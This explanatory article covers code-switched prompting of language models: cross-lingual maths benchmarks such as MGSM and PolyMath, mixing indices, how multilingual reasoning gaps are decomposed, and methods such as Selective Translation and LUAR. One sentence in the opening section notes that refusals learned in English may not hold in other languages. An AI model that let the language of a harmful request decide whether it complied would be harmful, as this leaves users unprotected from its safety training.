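# Code-switched prompting of language models: asking in one language and requesting the answer in another

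## Languages in the question, the reasoning and the answer

Code-switching is the use of more than one language within a single exchange, sentence or line of reasoning. Bilingual people do it constantly. Researchers who study language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) use it to find out which abilities carry over between languages. They ask a question in one language and request the reasoning or the answer in another, or they mix languages within the question. If a model can do something in English but fails at it in Swahili, the ability is in some sense tied to English. This matters to people who use these systems in other languages. It also matters for safety, because a model that declines a harmful request in English may not decline it in another language.

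A user might type a typical arithmetic problem in English and ask for the answer in Swahili: "Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans with three balls in each. How many does he have now?" A good reply ends with something like *Roger ana mipira 11* ("Roger has 11 balls"). The user has chosen the languages of the question and the answer, but not of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The step "two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven" could be in English, Swahili or even Chinese.

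There are three language settings: the input language (the question), the trace language (the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) and the answer language. An arrow points from input to trace, so en→sw means an English question with a Swahili trace, and sw→en means the reverse. Researchers have not always distinguished all three. *XCoT* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has one symbol for the language of the query and one for the language of the answer, but none for the language of the reasoning. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), the protocol for a planned experiment, sets all three separately.

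In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its steps before it answers. In 2022 users had to ask for this, usually by showing the model some worked examples; many newer models do it by default. In safety training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. A language's resource level is the amount of training text available in it, which varies enormously. English made up 78% of the training data of PaLM, a large Google model of 2022, French 3.3% and Swahili 0.005%. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) classes languages above 0.1% as high-resource. Others draw the line elsewhere, so "low-resource" can mean different things in different papers.

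### Three practices under one name

The Roger problem is a case of cross-lingual answering, in which the user asks a question in one language and requests the answer in another. Each part is in a single language.

The sentences of a mixed-language question contain words from two or more languages. One, the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar, and the other, the embedded language, supplies inserted words. Researchers often simply treat the language that contributes the most words as the matrix language.

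Models can also switch languages without being asked. For example, a user may ask a question entirely in Arabic, and the model's reasoning trace switches to Chinese or English partway through.

People often apply results about one of these practices to the others, which can be badly misleading. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, tested models on CodeMixQA, a benchmark of mixed-language questions, and found that scores were higher when the questions were more densely mixed. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that the density of unprompted switching had no significant effect on accuracy. The two studies measured different things, so the second result is not a failed replication of the first. Winata and colleagues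 chose how densely to mix the questions, whereas the mixing in the traces was produced by the models themselves, and a model may switch more when it is already struggling.

### MGSM and the prompts of 2023

The standard test is Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), which Shi and colleagues created in 2022. They took 250 problems from GSM8K, an English collection of grade-school word problems, and paid professional translators to put them into ten languages, including German, Chinese, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve, and the answer is a number written in the same digits in every language, so a short script can mark it.

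Two models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and PaLM, were tested under four conditions. The model gave only the answer, reasoned in the language of the question, reasoned in English, or received the question machine-translated into English and worked entirely in English. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the averages include English.

| Condition | GPT-3, average | GPT-3, Swahili | PaLM, average | PaLM, Swahili |
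|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 11.7 | 8.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 26.4 | 11.2 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Reasoning in English | 31.6 | 20.8 | 51.3 | 44.4 |
| Question translated into English first | 45.6 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |

On Swahili questions, PaLM scored 9.2 points higher with English reasoning than with Swahili reasoning, solving 23 more problems out of 250. But on Thai questions it did somewhat better with Thai reasoning (52.8%) than with English (49.6%), and on Chinese questions the choice made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues concluded only that English reasoning is a useful baseline.

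The language of the worked examples in the prompt also affected the results. With English reasoning throughout, PaLM averaged 51.3% when the example questions were in the language of the test question and 34.7% when they were in English. This 16.6-point difference is much larger than the three-point difference between the two trace languages. An experimenter who changes the language of the trace and the examples together will have trouble telling which change affected the score.

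In 2023 two groups designed prompts to take advantage of models' better performance in English. *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses a single English template for every language. The model receives a role and the request, restates the request in English, solves it step by step and gives the answer in a fixed format. On MGSM, this raised the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, from 23.3% to 70.0%.

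Much of that jump has little to do with language. The 23.3% came from a basic prompt that didn't ask the model to reason in steps, and a plain step-by-step instruction raised accuracy to 45.5%. Huang and colleagues got a better measure of the effect of language by deleting the restatement in English and keeping the rest of the template. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.6% on German questions and from 72.6% to 62.0% on Chinese ones, a larger loss than from deleting either the role or the step-by-step instruction. On an older model, text-davinci-003, the whole template did slightly worse than the plain step-by-step instruction (23.9% against 25.7%).

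In *Cross-lingual Prompting*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the model talk through the task in English in one turn and solve it in the next. Over the ten languages other than English, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 70.6% with this method, against 57.8% for ordinary reasoning in English and 51.0% for reasoning in the question's language. Machine translation of the question averaged 68.4%, only about two points lower, and did much better on Telugu questions (58.0% against 38.8%). When Qin and colleagues put both instructions into a single message, accuracy dropped by 10.4 points on average, so a good part of the benefit seems to have come from using two turns rather than from using English. They got their best average, 76.7%, by repeating the procedure in several languages and choosing the final answer by vote.

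These gains also may not extend far beyond arithmetic. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that accuracy on factual questions consistently fell when models had to think in English about a question in another language. Thinking in English may well affect arithmetic and factual recall differently.

### Measuring how mixed a text is

Researchers need to quantify the mixing in mixed-language questions and in reasoning traces that switch languages. Two common measures both rely on software that assigns a language to each word, which introduces some error. Lin and Jurgens report that theirs labels about 93% of words correctly.

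The Code-Mixing Index (CMI) is, in its simpler form, the share of words outside the most common language. Lin and Jurgens define it as

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\sum_i w_i - \max_i w_i}{n - u}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of words in language $i$, $n$ is the total number of words, and $u$ is the number of words that belong to no language in particular. Winata and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity:

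$$\text{CMI} = \frac{N - \max_i w_i + P}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of words and $P$ the number of switch points, places where two neighbouring words are in different languages. The second measure, the switch-point fraction, uses switch points alone:

$$\text{SPF} = \frac{P}{N - 1}$$

The denominator is the number of boundaries between words. Lin and Jurgens call this the I-Index and note that the two are mathematically identical.

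The sentence *Elle achète deux new cans avec tout son birthday money* ("She buys two new cans with all her birthday money") has ten words, six French and four English, and changes language three times, before *new*, *avec* and *birthday*. The index is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 under Lin and Jurgens's definition and (10 − 6 + 3)/10 = 0.7 under that of Winata and colleagues. The switch-point fraction is 3/9, or about 0.33.

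If a speaker instead uses six French words in a row and then four English ones, the number of switch points falls from three to one. The simpler index stays at 0.4 because it ignores order. The other index falls to 0.5, and the switch-point fraction falls to 1/9.

The two versions of the index have different ranges. For a text in two languages, the simpler one can never exceed 0.5, because the less common language has at most half the words. The version with switch points can exceed 1. If the four English words are scattered one by one among the six French ones, with French at both ends, the index is 1.2. One set of Marathi-English questions from Winata and colleagues has an index of 0.78, which no two-language text could reach on the simpler version. Someone who compared it with a 0.4 from Lin and Jurgens would think the Marathi-English text was almost twice as mixed, although only about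 a third of its words are outside the main language. Index values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match. The switch-point fraction is safer to compare across papers, but it doesn't measure how the words are divided between the languages.

### What a fair comparison needs

If a model solves fewer problems when part of the exchange is in Swahili, researchers need to rule out more mundane explanations before attributing the drop to the language.

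The questions have to be parallel, meaning that they pose the same problem in each language. Some questions in MGSM were not, although the benchmark was designed to be parallel and researchers assumed for years that it was. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found translation errors that change the answer. For example, an English problem in which every *second* glass is cheaper was translated into German as one in which every *additional* glass is cheaper. The scoring script also misread numbers in French format, where 2.000 means two thousand, and missed Bengali numerals. Correcting the translations and the script raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 98.4% and reduced the gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2. The Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, almost entirely because the script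 could now read the numerals.

Some of the gap is real. On the corrected data, GPT OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili. But the strongest models Peter and colleagues tested score so close to 100% in every language that MGSM is of little use for comparing them. Harder sets such as PolyMath can show larger differences.

A comparison also needs a same-language control. PaLM solved 44.4% of problems with Swahili questions and English reasoning, compared with 35.2% when both were in Swahili and 62.4% when both were in English. Switching the reasoning from Swahili to English therefore raised accuracy on Swahili questions by 9.2 points, but it remained 18 points lower than on English questions. Shi and colleagues did not test English questions with Swahili reasoning, so we cannot tell from their data whether PaLM's trouble with Swahili reasoning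 depended on the question also being in Swahili.

Evaluators also have to check that the model used the language it was told to use. Models sometimes reply wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for, which researchers call language confusion. A script that checks only for the number 11 will give full marks to an English answer when the user asked for Swahili. The reasoning trace needs the same check. If a model told to reason in Swahili reasons in English, its score should be recorded under English reasoning.

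Finally, the model needs an equal chance to finish in each language, which is hard to arrange because the same content takes more tokens (words or pieces of words) in some languages than in others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) traces most of the difference to how a tokenizer's design interacts with features of each language, such as its use of spaces. The worked examples in MGSM averaged 95 tokens in English, 130 in Swahili and 199 in Telugu for PaLM. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, so Shi and colleagues gave it six examples in English and one in Telugu. Having only one example probably hurt GPT-3's performance in Telugu, since PaLM's average with reasoning in the question's language dropped from 48.1% with six examples to 38.9% with one.

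With today's models, the limit on output length causes more trouble than the limit on input length. If the output limit is a fixed number of tokens, a reasoning trace in a language that needs more tokens may be cut off before it reaches an answer, and the scoring script then marks the problem as wrong. *Mind the Cap* (2026) presents evidence that the measured gap between languages changes with the limit, and recommends testing at several limits. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a Greek reasoning model, proposes setting the limit in words instead. This removes the part of the problem caused by the tokenizer, but the amount a word expresses also varies between languages. For example, a single Swahili verb often expresses what takes three or four words in English.

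In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, Thai questions took 2.71 times as many tokens as English ones for Anthropic's Claude, and the output was about twice as long. Question length predicted output length less well for OpenAI's GPT, so something besides how the tokenizer splits text seems to make a model's reasoning longer in some languages.

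## Understanding a question asked in another language

Even when PaLM reasoned in English, its accuracy on MGSM was 18 points lower for questions in Swahili than for questions in English. Since the reasoning language was the same, misreading the question is an obvious possible cause. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied newer reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace by default, and concluded that misreading causes most of the gap between languages.

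On one account, a model given a Swahili question converts it into its dominant reasoning language (usually English), reasons in that language, and then writes the answer in Swahili. The conversion is often visible, because many reasoning traces begin with an attempt to translate the question.

In a Korean problem from their collection, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour, and the task is to work out how much shorter it gets between 1 pm and 5 pm. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, misread "every hour" as "every minute". Its arithmetic was correct, but it converted the four hours into 240 minutes, multiplied by two and got 480 centimetres instead of 8.

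To find out how much of the gap comes from errors like this, Kang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in ten languages. Their main benchmark was PolyMath, which has 125 problems per language at each difficulty level. The Low level consists of grade-school problems from MGSM, the Medium level has exam questions and easier competition problems, and the High level has harder competition problems.

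### Dividing up the gap

To rule out misreading, the researchers kept the question in Swahili but began the trace with the original English version of the problem, worded as the model's own interpretation ("I understand the question as: ..."), and let the model continue from there. To rule out errors in writing the answer, they took the answer from the trace instead of the final response, so a model that worked out 11 in its trace and then garbled the Swahili reply still got credit.

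Qwen3-4B had the following scores on Swahili questions from PolyMath-Low.

| Condition | Symbol | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $S_0$ | 29.3 |
| Answer taken from the trace | $S_T$ | 31.7 |
| English translation supplied | $S_U$ | 88.0 |
| Both interventions | $S_{UT}$ | 90.1 |

The model's best language was English, at 96.5% without any intervention, so the gap $H$ is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points.

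The effect of one intervention can depend on whether the other is already in place. For Qwen3-1.7B, taking the answer from the trace raised Swahili accuracy by only 1.1 points on its own (from 7.2% to 8.3%), but by 11.8 points once the model had the translation (from 67.7% to 79.5%). This is presumably because a trace that starts from a misread question rarely contains a correct answer to recover. Kang and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each intervention adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

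$$\phi_U = \max\left\{0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\right]\right\}$$

$$\phi_T = \max\left\{0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_T - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_U)\right]\right\}$$

$$\phi_R = H - \phi_U - \phi_T$$

Here $\phi_U$ is the part of the gap due to understanding, $\phi_T$ the part due to writing the answer, and $\phi_R$ the rest, which they attribute to reasoning. For Qwen3-4B in Swahili:

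$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(88.0 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 31.7)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(58.7 + 58.4) \approx 58.6$$

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(31.7 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 88.0)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.4 + 2.1) \approx 2.3$$

$$\phi_R = 67.2 - 58.55 - 2.25 = 6.4$$

Understanding accounts for about 87% of the gap. The same calculation gives quite different results for other languages and levels (all for Qwen3-4B, in percentage points, with small discrepancies from rounding).

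| Questions | Gap | Understanding | Writing the answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Low | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Swahili, Medium | 29.1 | 22.4 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Swahili, High | 25.1 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Telugu, Low | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| German, Low | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

In German, a high-resource language, the gap is small and understanding explains less than a quarter of it. Kang and colleagues found the same tendency in their other models. They still favour understanding as the overall explanation because they weight each language by the size of its gap, and Swahili alone makes up more than 40% of the combined gap on PolyMath-Low.

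Reasoning's share of the gap shows no steady trend in Swahili as problems get harder, but the gap itself shrinks. Qwen3-4B's Swahili score rose from 29.3% on Low questions to 45.6% on Medium ones, while its English score fell from 96.5% to 74.7%. This is probably because the harder problems contain less language to misread. Ordinary words make up 88% of the text at the Low level but only 46% at the Medium level, where much of the rest is formulas.

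The larger Qwen3 models gained much less from the translation because they misread questions less often. Without the translation, the four models scored 7.2%, 29.3%, 61.3% and 73.3% on the Swahili questions in PolyMath-Low, from smallest to largest. With it, they scored 67.7%, 88.0%, 93.3% and 92.0%. The largest has only 14 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these results how often today's strongest models misread Swahili.

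Kang and colleagues also compared maths scores with translation ability. They had five models translate general text from each language into English, and GPT-4.1 rated the translations from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated very strongly (r = 0.951) with accuracy on PolyMath-Low, measured in each language as a fraction of accuracy in the best language. We would expect this if the models have to translate a question before they can solve it. But a model that has seen little Swahili text would probably be worse at everything in Swahili, so the correlation can't establish the cause by itself, and the intervention is much better evidence.

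### Other explanations for the gain

The part called reasoning is a residual, because Kang and colleagues did not intervene on the reasoning stage, which they say is difficult to do directly. If neither of the other two parts is negative, it equals the best language's score minus the score with both interventions, which for Swahili is 96.5 − 90.1 = 6.4. It includes anything the two interventions failed to fix, as well as random variation between runs. It can be negative when the gap is small. On Medium questions in Japanese, Qwen3-4B scored 75.5% with both interventions, above the 74.7% it scored in English without them. Kang and colleagues avoid most such cases by leaving out languages whose gap is not statistically significant.

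The traces were also mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. The small residual therefore means Qwen3-4B can solve most of these problems in English once it has them in English. It does not measure how well the model would reason in Swahili, and forcing a model to reason in the user's language often lowers its accuracy. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that naturally reasons in another language, such as Russian, may not have a distinct understanding stage.

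The supplied translation might also do more than correct a misreading. Because it is in English, it may steer the trace towards English, and the formulas would count any benefit from this as understanding. The traces were mostly English anyway, so on average there was little room for steering. But the trace could still drift into Swahili on a minority of questions, and these might well be the hardest for the model to understand. Opening the trace in English without the translation would help to separate the two effects. Kang and colleagues tried three other wordings and got similar results, but all three included the translation.

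English questions provide a partial check, because their "translation" just repeats the question. Adding it changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.5 points across the four test sets, so neither the wording nor the repetition has much effect. This check can't rule out steering toward English, though, because the traces for these questions are already in English.

Benchmark errors also complicate the measurement, since PolyMath-Low comes from MGSM, where Peter and colleagues found translations that change the answer. A model that correctly understands a mistranslated Japanese question will be marked wrong. If it then answers the original English question correctly, the formulas count the first error as a failure of understanding.

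Kang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4.1 translated the questions into English, and the results can be used to estimate the size of the problem. Because GPT-4.1 worked from the non-English text, its translations should reproduce most of that text's faults. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PolyMath-Low.

| Question language | No translation | GPT-4.1's translation | Original English |
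|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 90.4 | 94.4 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

Almost all of the gain remains in Swahili, but in Japanese it falls from 6.2 points to 2.2. GPT-4.1 may have made some mistakes, but some of the apparent misreading in Japanese probably comes from faults in the questions. The conclusion about understanding is therefore well supported for Swahili but rather uncertain for languages with small gaps.

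### Detecting a misread question

If a model fails mainly because it misreads some questions, it would help to detect which ones. Kang and colleagues count a question as misread if the model gets it wrong on its own but right with the English original. They count it as understood if the model gets it right on its own, and leave out questions it gets wrong both times. By this definition, the models understood more than 86% of the remaining questions, so a detector that never flagged a question as misread would be right most of the time. Kang and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on misread and understood questions, which would be 50% for a detector that flagged nothing.

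Some detectors need no special training. One prompts GPT-4.1-mini to read the question and the trace and judge whether the model understood the question. Another prompts the model itself to make that judgment. A third uses the probabilities the model assigned to next tokens as it wrote the trace, on the theory that a model is less certain when it has misunderstood the question.

The other two detectors learn from labelled examples. The first is a small language model that is given the question and the trace as text. The second, called a prober, is a simple classifier that is given the reasoning model's internal activations at the end of the trace.

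For Qwen3-4B on PolyMath-Low, the two trained detectors, the prober and the text classifier, scored 85.5% and 85.2%. Average token confidence scored 77.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 71.7%. Asking the model itself scored 61.6%, below the 66.2% from random guessing weighted by how often the model misreads each language. On gpt-oss-20b, the prober dropped to 75.4%, and both GPT-4.1-mini and the model's own judgement were close to 50%. For gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, the lowest token confidence in the trace scored 63.8%, slightly higher than either trained detector.

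Selective Translation uses the prober to decide which questions to translate. The model first works through the question in the usual way. If the prober then flags a misreading, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and the model starts again with the translation at the beginning of its trace. On PolyMath-Low, translating the flagged questions (19.3% of the total) raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%. With only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace as input to the prober, the average was still 87.6%.

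The improvement in Swahili, from 29.3% to 81.3%, accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in the average. The prober flagged 86.4% of the Swahili questions and 1.6% of the English ones. Judging by the same results, simply translating every Swahili and Telugu question and nothing else would have given an average of 87.8% with 20% of the questions translated, practically the same as Selective Translation. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, this much cruder rule would have done slightly better, 74.9% against 74.3%. The rule has the advantage of hindsight, since someone has to know beforehand which languages the model reads badly. Still, these results are only weak evidence that the prober can pick out individual misread questions within a language.

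The gains were also much smaller for gpt-oss-20b, which reads Swahili better. Selective Translation raised its average on PolyMath-Low from 88.0% to 88.9% and made no real difference on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

### Training a model to ask for a translation

A user who sees only the final answer may not be able to tell that the model misread the question. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b. A Swahili problem asks how many kittens a family has after adopting seven, when one of its cats has had three times that number and the other has had twelve. The correct answer is 40. The model's reasoning trace includes several readings of the Swahili and describes one phrase as ambiguous, but it arrives at 55 because it triples the twelve kittens instead of the seven. The final response gives 55 with a short calculation and no indication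 that the reading was uncertain.

Another test measured how common serious misunderstandings are among the questions that four models got wrong on PolyMath-Low, this time with Yoruba and Zulu among the ten languages. GPT-5.5 compared each final response with the question and judged whether the response showed such a misunderstanding.

| Model (1,250 questions each) | Serious misunderstandings among the wrong answers | Share |
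|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 358 of 433 | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 of 346 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 of 157 | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 of 142 | 42% |

Another model then checked the misunderstood cases for explicit statements that the wording or meaning of the question was unclear. Such statements were common in the traces, but the final responses tended to be confident. The counts also support the earlier conclusion about understanding, because they don't depend on supplying a translation and so can't result from steering. They also suggest that misreading matters less in stronger models, since it was involved in fewer than half of gpt-oss-120b's errors.

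If the doubt already appears in the trace, the model could perhaps learn to act on it. Kang and colleagues used a method they called LUAR to train Qwen3 models to call a translator partway through a trace. To learn when a translation helps, they first sampled four answers to each training question without a translation and four with one. They counted the translation as useful if it raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, for example from one in four to three in four.

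The model first learned to imitate correct traces, some of which included a call to the translator. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 without a translation, 1.1 with a translation that was useful by the definition above, and 0.9 with one that was not. A wrong answer earned 0. The training questions were only in Arabic, Thai and Swahili.

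The table gives Qwen3-4B's average over the three PolyMath levels and MMLU-ProX-Lite, again with Yoruba and Zulu included.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Questions translated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training or translation | 44.9 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without a translator | 46.0 | 0 |
| Selective Translation | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| LUAR | 54.4 | 20.3 |
| Every question translated | 55.4 | 100 |

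LUAR comes close to full translation in accuracy at less than half the estimated cost. It is also faster than Selective Translation, which has to start again after a misreading. LUAR's accuracy advantage over Selective Translation was less consistent. With Qwen3-8B, Selective Translation scored higher on PolyMath-Low (83.9% against 80.4%) and on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

Translation does not account for the whole gain either. LUAR raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 23.2% to 30.9% on High-level English questions, which need no translation. The model's traces had become shorter, averaging about 6,600 tokens compared with 9,300, which made them more likely to finish before the experiment's 12,288-token cutoff.

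The largest improvements were in languages that the original model could barely understand. On PolyMath-Low, the score for Zulu rose from 8.0% to 87.2% and the score for Yoruba from 8.5% to 56.3%, although neither was among the training languages. The crude rule of translating particular languages could not have produced these gains without test results for Zulu and Yoruba.

There is also some evidence that LUAR can distinguish questions that need translation from those that don't within the same language. Kang and colleagues compared questions that the original model always solved alone with questions that it solved only with a translation. In Yoruba, LUAR called the translator for 22.8% of the first group and 61.3% of the second. In Zulu, the figures were 59.0% and 94.3%. But in most other languages it hardly ever called the translator, even for the second group. It did so for only 7.7%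 of those questions in Telugu and none in Thai or Bengali.

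## Reasoning in a language other than the question's

A translation can correct a misreading, but it doesn't show whether the model could then reason in the user's language. The models Kang and colleagues studied seldom had to reason in that language, because they wrote their traces mostly in English. In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set the language of the trace themselves. They found that small open models can lose nearly all their accuracy on harder maths problems when they reason in Swahili or Telugu, even if the question is in English.

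### Four combinations of languages

Zhang and colleagues tested en→en, en→x, x→en and x→x, where the arrow again runs from question to trace and x is any of eleven languages other than English. Shi and colleagues had not tested en→x in 2022. Comparing en→x with en→en shows how much performance drops when a model reasons in another language and the question's language adds no difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues set the trace language by giving the model an instruction in that language and writing the first words of its trace, which the model then continued. The Swahili traces began *Nitaanza kufikiri kwa Kiswahili. Kwanza,* ("I will start thinking in Swahili. First,"). This worked well in most languages. According to language-detection software, Qwen3-4B kept to Swahili in 96.8% of its traces on Medium problems from PolyMath and to Telugu in all of them, but to Malay in only 78.4%. Answers were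 not marked wrong for having a trace in the wrong language, so reasoning in languages like Malay may reduce accuracy more than the scores show.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Medium problems, averaged over the languages in each group.

| Language x | en→en | en→x | x→en | x→x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (French, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean) | 53.6 | 44.5 | 35.0 | 29.9 |
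| Medium-resource (Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Bengali) | 53.6 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Low-resource (Swahili, Telugu) | 53.6 | 2.0 | 29.2 | 2.4 |

For the low-resource languages, changing only the trace language lowers accuracy from 53.6% to 2.0%, and changing only the question language lowers it to 29.2%. The two effects are not additive, since subtracting both drops from 53.6% would give −22.4%. With both changes, accuracy is 2.4%, about the same as with the trace changed alone. The model already gets almost everything wrong when it has to reason in Swahili or Telugu, so misreading the question can't lower accuracy much further.

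In the high-resource languages, the effects come closer to adding up. Changing the language of the trace lowers accuracy by 9.1 points and changing that of the question lowers it by 18.6, which predicts 25.9% for x→x. The actual score was 29.9%. Surprisingly, the question's language has the larger effect here, and I would not attribute this to misreading. Qwen3-8B, the next larger model, solved 48.8% of the Medium problems with Telugu questions and English traces but only 34.4% with French questions and English traces, though it surely reads French at least as well as Telugu. With French questions and French traces, it solved 47.2%. Some of this may be chance, since with 125 problems per language a score near 50% is uncertain by about nine points either way. But something about the x→en condition other than comprehension may also be lowering these scores.

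The collapse in low-resource languages occurs in more than one model. Qwen3-8B fell from 53.6% to 13.2% on Medium problems when it reasoned in Swahili or Telugu about English questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, fell from 50.4% to 12.8%, though it still averaged 46.4% in the high-resource languages. The drop is smaller on easier problems. On Low problems, Qwen3-4B scored 62.4% when it reasoned in Swahili and Telugu and 92.8% when it reasoned in English.

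### Comparing traces step by step

To find out where the traces go wrong, Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct solutions. A calculation such as 1000 − 250 = 750 is the same in Swahili as in English, so they could compare the mathematics and ignore the wording. Qwen3.6-Plus, a newer Alibaba model, wrote five English solutions to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned each solution into a graph whose nodes are mathematical steps, with arrows from each step to the steps that depend on it. GPT-5.4 then read the trace and marked each step in the graph as established, partly attempted, wrong or missing.

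In one of their examples, a quarter of 1,000 pieces go on the board, then a third of the remainder. A simple graph for finding how many pieces are left could have five steps.

| Step | Depends on | In the Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total = 1000 | – | Established |
| 2. Placed first = 1000 ÷ 4 = 250 | 1 | Established |
| 3. Remainder = 1000 − 250 = 750 | 1, 2 | Missing |
| 4. Placed next = 750 ÷ 3 = 250 | 3 | Wrong |
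| 5. Left = 750 − 250 = 500 | 3, 4 | Wrong |

The model skipped the remainder and took a third of 250 instead of a third of 750, which made every later step wrong.

The first score, committed anchor recall (CAR), is the share of steps that the trace establishes:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{\text{steps established}}{\text{steps in the graph}} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4$$

The second, path monotonic fidelity (PMF), is the share of dependencies that the trace keeps. A dependency counts if the trace establishes both steps and doesn't put the later one first. The graph has six dependencies, and only the one from step 1 to step 2 survives:

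$$\text{PMF} = \frac{\text{dependencies kept}}{\text{dependencies in the graph}} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17$$

The third, the harmful action rate (HAR), is the share of harmful moves among the moves GPT-5.4 can judge against the graph. Harmful moves include making arithmetic errors, using the wrong quantity and repeating a step needlessly. If GPT-5.4 judges three calculations in this trace and marks the last two as harmful, the rate is 2/3.

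Each trace receives the scores from the best-fitting of the five graphs, so the model isn't penalised for choosing a different valid method. The table shows Qwen3-4B's averages for English questions at the Medium level.

| Trace language | Steps established | Dependencies kept | Harmful moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Bengali | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
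| Telugu | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

French traces contain nearly as much of the solution as English ones, while Swahili traces contain hardly any of it.

Because language models build the graphs and do the aligning, these scores could reflect those models' mistakes as well as Qwen's. Two annotators therefore audited 240 traces in French, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. They accepted 97.5% of the steps and 96.5% of the dependencies in the graphs, and the automatic scores for steps and dependencies correlated at more than 0.95 with scores based on the annotators' corrections. They also confirmed 90% of the moves that GPT-5.4 had marked as harmful, but only 65% in French. These percentages don't account for any harmful moves GPT-5.4 missed. The method seems good enough for comparing Swahili with English, but less suited to measuring small differences between English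 and French.

Traces that ended in a correct answer had established 91% of the steps on average, while the rest had established 36%. Some of this difference is built into the measure, since the answer is itself the last step of the graph. A model also loses the same marks for later steps whether it tried them and failed or never reached them because it got stuck or ran out of tokens.

### How much of the collapse is repetition

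In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model correctly works out in Swahili that nine eggs are left each day. It then writes *Mayai yaliyobaki ni 9* ("The remaining eggs are 9") again and again, and never multiplies by the seven days. When it starts again from the same prompt, it gets the right answer, 63.

Their method, Loop-Retry, automates this. It pauses the trace after a quarter of the token limit (2,048 tokens for Medium problems) and checks the last 256 tokens for repeated sequences. If it finds a loop and the most recent text contains no new mathematics, it discards the trace and has the model try again, up to five attempts in total. It does not use the correct answer.

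The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Medium problems, with English questions and traces in Swahili or Telugu.

| Method | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Stronger repetition penalty | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| One new attempt at every problem | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| Loop-Retry | 35.2 | 8.8 |

The scores without intervention are higher than in the four-way comparison, where Qwen3-4B got 0.0% in Swahili and 4.0% in Telugu. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be because the retry experiments used three random seeds and a mild repetition penalty from the start. A repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written.

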